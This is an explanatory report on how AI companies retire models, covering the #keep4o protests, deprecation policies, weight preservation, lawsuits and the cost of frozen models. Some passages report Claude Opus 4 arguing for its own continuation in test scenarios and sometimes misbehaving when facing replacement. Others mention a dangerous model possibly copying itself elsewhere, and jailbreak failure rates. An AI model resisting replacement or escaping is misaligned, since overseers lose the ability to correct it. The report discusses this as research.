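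These ratios rest on few posts, since only 72 contained explicit or coercive language. Of the 41 that said plainly that OpenAI had taken away a choice, about 15% also claimed rights, the same rate as in posts with little or no such language. The difference came from the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", of which 16 claimed rights. The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the whole sample, so a few people could have influenced the result. The two measures are also close in meaning, because a user who writes that OpenAI "forced" a change is already complaining about consent.

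Lai presents the link as an association, but the campaigners' press release cites it as proof that people whose choice is taken away are twice as likely to join the resistance. Every post in the sample already carried the campaign's hashtag, so the study cannot show what makes people join.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used a much larger sample that covers both withdrawals. It has 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts, in 38 languages, dated from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to code the posts. It classified 57,419 posts as clear enough to analyse, and 22,879 of those as giving an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to changes in it. Each post could have up to two reasons.

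| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and an ongoing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style of interaction and quality of responses | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and a history of working together | 11.4% |
| Other | 1.6% |

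Attachment was the most common reason, but it appeared in little more than a third of these posts. Of the posts about personalised help, including help with work and study, 63% also mentioned trust or a relationship, so the protesters who missed a tool overlapped with those who missed a friend.

Both studies found more attachment than practical reliance, but their percentages are not directly comparable. Lai's are shares of all posts, while Wu's, shown in the table, leave out posts that gave no reason. As shares of all the posts Wu could analyse, Wu's figures fall to about 15% for trust and relationship and about 5% for personalised help, compared with Lai's 27% and 13%. Lai's posts also come from the first days of the dispute, when few people could have tested GPT-5 thoroughly. By February 2026 users had had six months to try the alternatives, and many still found them inadequate.

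Wu's study has a larger sample than Lai's, but it is not more reliable in every respect. The people who used the hashtag posted often, about ten times each on average in Wu's sample and four times in Lai's. The checks on the automated coding are also unfinished. A human researcher recoded the reasons given in 200 posts and compared the results with the majority coding from five models. Agreement on the six main reasons ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Nobody has yet checked the coding of users' demands in this way.

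Both studies examine people who protested. Users who preferred GPT-5 or didn't care had no reason to post under #keep4o, so neither sample can show what share of GPT-4o's users objected. Neither Lai nor Wu measured whether the change harmed anyone. A post about heartbreak shows how its author chose to describe the loss in public, on a platform where dramatic posts attract attention.

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, come closer to measuring harm. They identified 30 occasions since 2023 when a company altered or ended an AI companion, across 19 platforms including ChatGPT, and compared the language in related Reddit forums before and after. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose immediately. Several of these were worse when the change cut off more of what sustained the relationship, or when the company gave users less help with the transition.

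This finding is a reason to take the protesters' distress seriously, but it has limits. Do and colleagues included a change only if it had provoked a documented negative reaction or ended users' access entirely, so their sample leaves out other changes that passed quietly. They tracked forums instead of individuals, so some of the rise may come from distressed people posting more. The result is also an average over many events, so the effect of losing GPT-4o may have been larger or smaller.

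### Which demands oppose change itself?

"Keep 4o" could mean several things. Wu found explicit demands in 27,560 posts, and a post could contain more than one. The table shows the six demands that bear most directly on how OpenAI manages its models.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand | What it opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Explain decisions and answer for their effects | 46.3% | The manner of the change |
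| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42.1% | The retirement, or only its timing |
| Stop switching models and altering GPT-4o's behaviour | 20.8% | Changes to a model in service |
| Let users choose their model and refuse a switch | 19.8% | The manner, unless the right has no end date |
| Give fair notice, help with moving and an adequate replacement | 11.6% | Mostly the manner |
| Preserve old versions or release the weights | 3.5% | The loss of the model, whoever runs it |

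Most posts that made a demand asked for something besides access to GPT-4o. Only 19% asked for access alone, and 58% didn't ask for it at all. The demand for access is also ambiguous, because a user who writes "bring back 4o" may want the model for six more months or permanently.

A company can meet the demand for notice and still retire every model on schedule. Notice may also help the people who need it most. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, warning people before ending an immersive conversation with an AI reduced their feelings of loss, especially if they were strongly attached. The demand for an adequate replacement is harder to meet. If "adequate" means that the new model does the same work about as well, OpenAI can test for it. If it means the same personality, only GPT-4o qualifies, and the request becomes a demand never to retire it.

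Choice is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that subscribers pick from the models OpenAI currently runs, which leaves the company free to retire any of them. It can also mean that every user may refuse any switch, which would let a single user force the company to keep a model running indefinitely.

The campaign's leaders asked for more than most of the posts did. Their press release demanded the immediate restoration of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, the release of its text-only weights and a public apology, and called for the model's permanent preservation. They threatened to cancel their subscriptions together on 13 February. Releasing the weights would be compatible with retirement, since OpenAI could stop running the model while others continued to use it. But OpenAI could not recall the copies or correct faults in them, and the people running them could leave out the filters and routing that ChatGPT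 had used.

Anyone who wants to preserve GPT-4o must also decide which version to preserve. OpenAI changed the model repeatedly while it was in service, and in April 2025 it withdrew one update that had made the model too flattering. According to Wu, the newest dated snapshot is from November 2024, and OpenAI has never issued one for the later version that ChatGPT users knew. A customer who pays for the November snapshot is therefore not getting quite the model that people were mourning.

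### Attachment and the correction of faults

The depth of the protesters' attachment is their strongest evidence, but it can also count against them. Naito (2025) argues in *The GPT-4o Shock* that the more attached people are to a model, the harder it is, commercially and politically, for a company to change it, even for the sake of safety. On this view, a provider has a limited time after release to correct a model's behaviour without a user revolt.

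Naito read 150 posts from the first 48 hours after the August withdrawal and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito also compared the episode with earlier changes. When the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion added safety filters, users mostly complained about restrictions and performance. When the companion app Replika restricted role-play in 2023, its users grieved, as GPT-4o's users did later. The comparison fits the theory, but it covers only four cases. The posts show that people were attached, but they don't show that a company postponed a repair because of it.

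GPT-4o's own history is better evidence. OpenAI had acknowledged that the model sometimes missed signs of delusion or dependency, yet it restored GPT-4o within days of the protests and kept it in ChatGPT for six more months. Switching sensitive conversations to another model was a milder correction, since GPT-4o stayed available and was replaced only for some messages. Many users fought that too. Some fairly complained that the switching was secret and triggered too broadly, but a campaign that opposes both retiring a model and correcting it leaves the provider with few ways to deal with a fault.

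*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern. Some users see this problem in themselves. One interviewee in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) missed GPT-4o's compassion and disliked its replacement, but named emotional dependence on ChatGPT as the biggest concern.

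Protesters can be deeply attached to GPT-4o and still be right that its successor does worse at a particular task, or that 15 days is not plenty of notice. In Wu's study, about 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to portrayals of users as addicted or deluded, or to similar attempts to discredit them. They had some cause to object, because in November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote publicly that GPT-4o was insufficiently aligned and that they hoped it would die soon. Campaigners also point out that OpenAI had encouraged the attachment, since Altman promoted the model's launch with a reference to *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with an AI.

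If Naito is right, providers should plan for attachment before it forms. Naito recommends gradual releases, clear retirement dates and a short period in which the old and new models run side by side. These measures would have helped OpenAI as well as its users. If OpenAI had announced in August 2025 that GPT-4o would be retired in three months, it might have retired the model by November. Instead it withdrew GPT-4o without warning, had to bring it back, and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026.

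## What do AI companies promise when they retire a model?

Sam Altman promised ChatGPT's users "plenty of notice" but didn't say how much. AI companies make more specific promises to developers, whose software sends requests to models through a programming interface (API). The companies mostly promise time to move to another model, and seldom promise to keep the old one available.

The table compares the policies that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 with Google's Gemini documentation, part of which dates from earlier that year.

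| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and image generators, as little as two weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models | None stated |
| Exceptions | Safety or compliance concerns | None stated | None stated |
| Access after shutdown | Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity | None as a rule; Claude Opus 3 is an exception | None to the old model, though Google often sends requests to a newer one |
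| Weights | Nothing stated | Kept for at least as long as the company exists | Nothing stated |

A company can also change its policy while customers depend on a model. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the three-month minimum notice period applied only to specialised variants. By November OpenAI had extended it to image generators, and on 10 November it gave three months' notice for `gpt-image-2`, released in April. Customers who adopted that model in the summer had apparently been entitled to six months' notice.

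### Why the safety exception matters

OpenAI reserves the right to retire a model with less notice than usual for reasons of safety or compliance. Without such an exception, a company that had promised six months' notice would have to break its promise or leave a model running after discovering that it could help people make biological weapons. In August, OpenAI added that it would still give as much notice as reasonably possible when it uses the exception.

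Customers lose little by accepting a safety exception, since few would want to depend on a model dangerous enough to trigger it. But OpenAI alone decides what counts as a safety concern, so the exception would be easier to trust if the company had to name the concern each time it used the exception.

Anthropic's policy states no exception, so read literally it would give customers 60 days' notice even when a model is dangerous. In practice, Anthropic would probably withdraw the model anyway or tighten the safety filters around it. It would still be better to write an exception for emergencies into the policy, so that nobody has to argue about the notice period during one.

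### Shutdowns around the end of 2026

The companies' own notices show how much time customers actually get.

| Model | Notice | End of service | Time given | Stated minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 6 months | 6 months |
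| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days | 60 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days | 60 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 14 days | None |

OpenAI gave customers of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 half of its own minimum notice. *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), from the technology site Digital Matters, points out that OpenAI gave no reason, so the company has not publicly relied on the safety exception. The last weeks of notice also fall over Christmas and New Year. OpenAI's recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs less per token (a short piece of text) than any of the four models. But by default it reasons before it answers, which can slow replies, raise the total cost and break older website plugins. Someone who set up a chatbot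 in 2024 and hasn't changed it since now has to find out which model it uses and test a new one.

In OpenAI's favour, it has kept GPT-4o available for a long time. The two remaining snapshots date from August and November 2024, and they will be shut down about a month after GPT-5, which succeeded GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI also lets software look up a model's shutdown date, which helps developers who don't read announcements.

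On OpenAI's community forum, one user complained that the January shutdown came "without required notice". That user wants OpenAI to keep its word, and three more months would settle the complaint. In another thread, a user asks OpenAI not to deprecate GPT-4.1 until there is a "Genuine Behavioral Replacement". That phrase is as ambiguous as the #keep4o protesters' demand for an adequate replacement. If it means a model that never does worse, the wait may never end, because every upgrade that Xu and Wu tested made some answers reliably worse.

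Advance notice doesn't help customers much when the company offers no replacement. In March 2026 OpenAI gave six months' warning that it would remove Sora 2, its video generator, from the API, and it recommended no replacement. Customers had to find another company's product or give up video generation.

Anthropic has kept its promise, but it used to give longer notice. It gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 in January 2025 and for Claude Opus 3 that June. Since December 2025, every notice has been 60 to 62 days. The company partly makes up for this by publishing a tentative earliest retirement date for each active model. For Claude Fable 5.2, for example, the date is 9 November 2027, a year after its release, so a customer who chooses it now can plan more than 60 days ahead.

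### Google's automatic replacements

In March 2026, Google Cloud still typically set a stable model's retirement date when it released the model, and blocked new access a month before that date. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on 17 June 2025, was due for retirement exactly a year later. By May, Google Cloud had postponed this to 16 October 2026 at the earliest, and it gave no retirement date for its newest models.

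Customers of the Gemini API, Google's more direct service for developers, have had less warning. On 18 September 2026 Google told them that its 2.5 models were not deprecated and would run until further notice. On 2 November it deprecated two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements. Since 1 December Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and charged Gemini 3.8 Flash prices for them.

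Newer models can be retired even sooner. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August and replaced it with Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October, with no earlier warning in its release notes. On 15 December, about two months after releasing Gemini 4 Argon, Google will start sending that model's requests to Gemini 4 Carbon. The two models accept the same requests at the same price, so existing software should keep working. But Carbon may reason for longer on complex tasks, which would make its answers slower and more expensive.

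Google keeps the service available by rerouting requests, but this makes it less predictable, because a name that customers took for a fixed version has become an alias. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that this is worse than a shutdown, because a shutdown produces an obvious error on the first day, while a rerouted request returns an answer from a different model. Some requests also fail because they use settings that the new model rejects.

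Firerun's argument is strong in the case of the meter-reading firm. If its model shut down, the bills would stop and somebody would notice at once. If Google replaced the model, the bills would keep going out, and the firm might learn of any new mistakes through complaints from households. But for a hobbyist's chatbot, a slightly different answer is usually better than none. Google could let each customer choose between an error message and a substitute model.

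A model's retirement date also depends on who sells it. Amazon Bedrock sets its own dates for Anthropic's models. The forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* reports that one Google platform listed 20 October 2026 for that model and another listed no shutdown date. Customers therefore have to check the page of the company they pay.

### Fine-tuned models

Customers who have fine-tuned a model have more to lose than a prompt when it is retired. In fine-tuning, a customer trains a provider's model, called the base model, further on its own examples, such as thousands of correctly labelled meter photographs. Only that customer uses the resulting version, but it runs on the provider's machines. When OpenAI shuts down a base model, it shuts down the fine-tuned versions on the same schedule, so versions based on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working on 14 January 2027.

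The customer still has the training examples, but can't use them to make a new version at OpenAI, which is closing the service:

- On 7 May 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one.
- On 2 July it excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- It planned to stop all new self-serve jobs on 6 January 2027, and in late November moved that date forward to 15 December, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

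In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer expected OpenAI to give six months' notice before retiring GPT-4.1, and therefore the same notice for its fine-tuned versions. OpenAI's policy made this reasonable, but the fine-tuned versions got three months.

Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, plans to run its customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o until 31 March 2027. This later date suggests that OpenAI's January deadline was a choice about its own service and that nothing about the model required it.

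These customers have a better case for extra time than people who only have to edit a prompt. They paid to train the old version, and they must now find out whether an ordinary new model can match it. Sometimes it will, since GPT-6 Luna is much newer than GPT-4o. If it doesn't, they need time to collect examples and train a model somewhere else. They have a weaker case for keeping the old version permanently, because the training data took them the most work and they can reuse it elsewhere.

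### What Anthropic promises besides notice

In November 2025 Anthropic went further than the other two companies. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, it promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to record any preferences the model expresses about future models, though it did not promise to act on them.

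Anthropic gives four reasons for concern about retiring models. Two of them, harm to users and harm to researchers, are about people who depend on a model. The rest of the dispute over reliability also depends on such reasons.

Another reason is model welfare, which Anthropic calls the most speculative. If a model has experiences or preferences that matter morally, retiring it might wrong the model. This concern would apply even if nobody used the model any more, so it is separate from reliability and doesn't support a customer's claim that an update will break a product.

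The remaining reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it was about to be taken offline and replaced, especially if the new model did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but sometimes misbehaved when the testers left it no other option. Anthropic hopes models will find retirement less threatening if the company handles it with more care, and also tries to train them to respond better.

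In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that a company should never deploy an AI it has to placate. The objection is convincing when applied to the tests, because a model that resists replacement gives its maker a stronger reason to keep the ability to replace it. But Anthropic can keep that ability and still store the weights, and it describes storing them as a small, low-cost step.

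Haggstrom also argues against storing the weights of every model. If Anthropic discovered that a deployed model was extremely dangerous and kept its weights, someone might steal them, or the model might copy itself elsewhere. Anthropic's commitment makes no exception for this case. One reader of the essay suggested keeping such a model offline in a secure facility until a fixed deletion date, so that researchers could study what went wrong. Immediate deletion would be safer if the facility could not be trusted.

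Stored weights make it possible for Anthropic to bring a retired model back, but they don't help a customer whose requests start to fail on the retirement date.

### Claude Opus 3

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to API customers who applied for access. Anthropic said in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it would grant these applications liberally. It chose Opus 3 for continued access because many users loved its character and researchers found it interesting. People who oppose retiring models on grounds of reliability want this kind of access.

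Anthropic also gave Opus 3 a blog, because the model had expressed interest during its retirement interview in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works". Anthropic agreed to publish weekly essays for at least three months, and staff reviewed the essays but did not edit them. The blog did not help customers whose software needed Opus 3.

Neither of the interviews that Anthropic has described supports an argument against retirement. Opus 3 said it was at peace with being retired. Claude Sonnet 3.6, which Anthropic interviewed in a pilot, was generally neutral but asked for more support for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then published a support page for those users. These answers are weak evidence of what a model wants, if it wants anything, because the context of the interview can bias them, as Anthropic acknowledges.

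Anthropic has not promised to keep any other model available in this way, because the cost of serving old models rises as their number grows.

### Research that nobody can repeat

Retiring a model causes a particular problem for researchers, because other scientists should be able to repeat a published experiment and can't if the model is no longer available. In March 2023 OpenAI gave only a few days' notice that it would close access to Codex, an early code-writing model used in many published studies. After researchers protested, OpenAI kept it available to them through a special access programme.

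The problem now also affects Chen and colleagues' comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. OpenAI shut down the March version on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the June version's shutdown for 23 October. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reported that the October shutdown went ahead. Researchers can no longer send the same questions to both versions through OpenAI's ordinary API, so anyone disputing whether GPT-4 could really recognise prime numbers will have to rely on saved answers.

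Newer work will soon have the same problem. Wu coded the #keep4o posts with GPT-4o Mini, and after 14 January other researchers won't be able to rerun that step through OpenAI. They can still have people or another model code the same posts, which would be a better check on Wu's conclusions than rerunning GPT-4o Mini. Being able to rerun the same model matters more when the study is about that model, as it was for Chen and colleagues.

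None of this requires a company to keep every model open to the public. Researchers need far less capacity than millions of customers do, and Anthropic's system of access by application would meet most of their needs if it covered more models. Researchers can also publish every answer they collect. In October 2026, a user of OpenAI's forum was looking for other people's archived outputs from a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. That search would have been unnecessary if enough outputs had been public. For some questions, researchers can choose models with downloadable weights, as Cacioli did with Llama, and keep their own copies.

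These remedies come too late for the last ChatGPT version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI never gave it a fixed snapshot. Developers could reach the later ChatGPT versions through the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest`, but OpenAI removed the alias on 17 February 2026, four days after it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Researchers can study the last version only through the conversations that people saved, unless OpenAI has kept that version's weights and gives them access.

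## What does it cost to keep a model unchanged?

OpenAI could have avoided the #keep4o protests by leaving GPT-4o in ChatGPT permanently, but it would have had to pay for the machines and staff to run it. An unchanged model also keeps its known faults and its original defences against misuse, and its answers gradually go out of date. Much of the resulting harm falls on people who never asked to keep the model.

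### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

On 6 November 2025, while subscribers could still choose GPT-4o, lawyers sued OpenAI on behalf of six adults and a teenager. Four of the seven had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the suits alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative and dangerously sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree).

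OpenAI disputes such claims. Later that month it answered a separate suit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used ChatGPT.

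The cases are still at an early stage. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 of them, including the Raine case (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The two sides disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The litigation could last for years, according to a report from a July hearing (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

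On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states also sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were allegedly harmful. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note a parallel charge that the company falsely describes ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". Many #keep4o users would have described GPT-4o in the same words. Both sides could be accurate about their own cases, because a model can be dependable company for one person and go along with another person's delusion, although a model that regularly goes along with delusions is predictable rather than reliable.

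The lawsuits are weak evidence of the harm done by keeping GPT-4o, since they mostly attack OpenAI's decision to release it. The harm that counts against keeping a model is what it does after its provider has a safer replacement. The alleged harm also continued after GPT-4o was retired. One of the newest suits concerns a 15-year-old in Lebanon who, according to the complaint, began to express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March 2026, about six weeks after GPT-4o was removed from ChatGPT.

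### Did OpenAI have a safer model?

In August 2025 OpenAI reported that, by its own measurements, GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. It updated GPT-5 on 3 October and asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the new version with GPT-4o on difficult conversations. It published the results in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

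| Subject of the conversation | Reduction in undesired answers, compared with GPT-4o | Answers reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 507 |
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 39% | 677 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 630 |

These are relative reductions, so if GPT-4o gave an undesired answer in 50 of 100 hard conversations about emotional reliance, the new model would do so in 29. OpenAI did not publish the clinicians' underlying rates. It picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so both models would do much better in ordinary use. OpenAI also defined what counted as undesired, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, differences this large are hard to explain by that disagreement.

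Even the small share of ChatGPT users who are at risk amounts to many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.2 million people if it had 800 million weekly users at the time. The estimate covers all of ChatGPT's models, and the share was probably higher among people who deliberately chose GPT-4o.

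GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for more than four months after the October update. During that time OpenAI sent some sensitive conversations to safer models, so the added risk was smaller than the table suggests. Many of GPT-4o's defenders also wanted OpenAI to stop this switching, which would have exposed users to the full added risk.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August, had a similar fault. On OpenAI's automated test of emotional reliance, the August version behaved as desired in 50% of conversations and the October version in 97%. The gap is partly due to the test, which OpenAI built from cases that its existing models handled badly. But a customer who had insisted on keeping the August version would have missed the improvement.

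### A comparison that partly favours GPT-4o

OpenAI has an interest in showing that its newer models are safer. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, an independent comparison by Michael and Anastasia Keeman, has more mixed results. To test the protesters' complaint that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy, the Keemans compared GPT-4o with o4-mini, a reasoning model, and GPT-5 Mini, the smaller model that free users of ChatGPT had at the time.

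A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six about companionship. In each, a user sends ten scripted messages that grow more intense, press for advice, test the model's limits and then move towards a resolution. Each model went through each scenario five times, and together the models produced 2,100 answers. A language model scored every answer out of 10 on six measures.

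| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5 Mini | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | No |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | Yes |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | Yes |
| Reliability (facts and referrals) | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | Yes |
| Consistency of persona | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | No |
| Boundaries between AI and user | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | No |
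| Weighted total | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | No |

Responses from GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4o barely differed in empathy. GPT-5 Mini was better at detecting when someone was in danger. GPT-4o was better at avoiding harmful advice and keeping to topics a chatbot should advise on, and it did slightly better on facts and referrals.

GPT-4o's worst failures do not show in the average scores. In a scenario where a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress, GPT-4o's score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, and it missed the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5 Mini's score never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o did better in a scenario about panic attacks, scoring 9.68 for the safety of its advice against GPT-5 Mini's 7.64. When a manipulative user pressed for unsafe medical advice, all three models gave in at the second turn, but GPT-4o kept a perfect score for boundaries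 through the first six turns while the others fell to 8.

GPT-5 Mini's small lead in the total depends on how the Keemans weighted the categories. They gave crisis detection 30% of the total and advice safety 20%, because they consider a missed crisis the worst error. If those two weights were swapped, both models would score 9.20. The Keemans' choice is defensible, but unsafe advice can also be fatal. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for her to taper off the medicine that was keeping her alive.

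Neither model was more predictable in every respect. GPT-4o's scores for crisis detection varied about twice as much as GPT-5 Mini's, but its scores for advice varied less. The Keemans suggest that people loved GPT-4o because its variability produced occasional moments of unusual insight, which they remembered, whereas a person in crisis is in no position to notice that the model has missed the crisis. Their point about crises is more convincing than their explanation of why people loved GPT-4o. On empathy, the quality that users said they missed, GPT-4o was only slightly more variable than GPT-5 Mini, and o4-mini was more variable than either, yet there was no campaign to keep it.

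The study has several other weaknesses. The first author founded the company that makes the scoring tool, and nobody has yet checked the tool's scores against those of human experts. GPT-5 Mini is a small model, so the results may not hold for the full GPT-5 that paying subscribers received. The Keemans used GPT-4o through the API, which may have offered a different version from the one in ChatGPT. A scripted user can't respond to what the model says. A score for empathy doesn't measure humour or spontaneity, which some users missed more than empathy.

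Even so, the study suggests that keeping GPT-4o would have preserved a strength as well as a fault, because the model was more careful with advice but worse at recognising danger. The provider would do best to improve how the model recognises danger without making its advice less careful, which it can't do if the model must stay unchanged.

### Defences against misuse

Providers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, and later versions are often harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant, released only seven weeks apart. The table shows how often each version produced forbidden content when testers used known jailbreaks.

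| Type of request | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Violence | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Sexual content | 4.6% | 3.1% |

Failures fell by between a third and almost a half. In a separate set of difficult tests without these jailbreaks, the October version did better in 12 of 13 categories. The share of acceptable answers to requests about violent wrongdoing, for example, rose from 78.2% to 83.4%. Only the share for extremism fell, from 93.3% to 92.5%. OpenAI gives no margins of error, so such a small decline may be due to chance. The company's own automated graders scored all of these tests.

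GPT-4 also became more resistant to a popular jailbreak between the two 2023 versions that Chen and colleagues tested. In both cases, customers who stayed with the older snapshot kept its weaker defences.

This evidence shows that newer versions resist attacks better. It doesn't quite show that an old version's resistance declines, since a frozen model would score about the same if testers gave it the same jailbreaks every year. But attackers would learn, and once somebody finds and shares a way past the model's training, that method keeps working on the model until the provider changes something.

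If a provider discovers a serious weakness in a model, it may be able to update the filters around the model instead of changing the weights. Customers who want stability have reason to welcome such filters, because without them the provider may have to withdraw the model. An old model is also usually less capable, so an attacker who gets past its defences may gain less than from a newer one. This advantage is larger for harms that require expert knowledge, such as designing a weapon, than for harms that don't, such as harassment.

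Standards of testing change too. OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance and for delusions and mania did not exist when it released the August version of GPT-5. When it later ran the test for delusions and mania on that version, only 27.3% of the answers were acceptable. In August 2026 OpenAI published tests of behaviour towards users under 18 for the first time, in the safety report for an update to GPT-5.6. A provider that keeps old models in service therefore has to keep testing them, or it will know only how they performed by the standards in use when they were released.

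### A fixed model in a changing world

A model's weights don't wear out, so if the surrounding software works properly, a frozen model answers the same question about as well in its third year as in its first. It loses accuracy because people start asking it different questions or the right answers change.

Suppose the meter-reading firm's model reads 98% of old mechanical meters correctly but only 80% of new digital ones. While one household in ten has a digital meter, the model gets 96.2% of all readings right. Once six in ten have one, accuracy falls to 87.2% even though the model hasn't changed, and the firm sends out more than three times as many wrong bills. If the firm tested the model only once, in the first year, its records would still show an accuracy of 96%.

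In that example, the mix of photographs changes, but the correct reading of each photograph stays the same. In other tasks, the correct answer can change. A chatbot that learned last year's tax rates will keep quoting them just as confidently after the government raises them. The operator can often fix this without retraining, by adding the current rates to the prompt or connecting the model to an up-to-date database. But somebody has to notice which facts have changed, and adding a document to the prompt won't enable a model to read a kind of meter display it handles badly.

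Retraining doesn't reliably fix a model, because it changes which mistakes the model makes, as it did with Yan and colleagues' image models. If the meter-reading firm retrains its model on digital meters, it may find new errors on the mechanical ones. An update aimed at one problem can also make another slightly worse. The October version of GPT-5 Instant was much better with distressed users, but its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, fell from 46% to 44%, and its rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%.

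Retraining can even do harm if the old model has influenced the new training data. For example, a hospital might use a model to warn doctors when patients are likely to deteriorate. The doctors treat those patients and many recover, so the warnings look like false alarms in the hospital's records. A new model trained on those records without any account of the treatment would classify such patients as low-risk and fail to warn about them. The hospital would do better to keep its old model until it can correct the data.

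So a change in the world is a reason to measure a frozen model's accuracy on recent cases, but only sometimes a reason to retrain it. The meter-reading firm could do this measurement cheaply by having a person read a few hundred new photographs each month. If the model is still accurate, the firm has good evidence for leaving it alone, much better than a lack of complaints.

### Machines and staff

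Anthropic says it has to retire old models to make room for new ones, because the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to their number. By that account, keeping ten models available costs about ten times as much as keeping one.

To answer quickly, a provider must keep a model's weights loaded in the memory of expensive chips, even when few people are using it. Providers save money by processing many requests together, but they can't combine requests for different models. Engineers also have to check that each model still works whenever they change the serving software or add a new type of chip. Anthropic's serving bugs in 2025, for example, affected old models as well as new ones.

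An old model with few users needs far fewer chips than a popular one, so its total running cost is lower. In late 2025 VentureBeat reported that OpenAI considered one such model, the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o in its API, a legacy system with relatively low use. But each request can cost more, because the cost of keeping the model ready is spread over fewer requests. If that cost is $1,000 a day (an invented figure), it comes to one cent per request at 100,000 requests a day and one dollar per request at 1,000.

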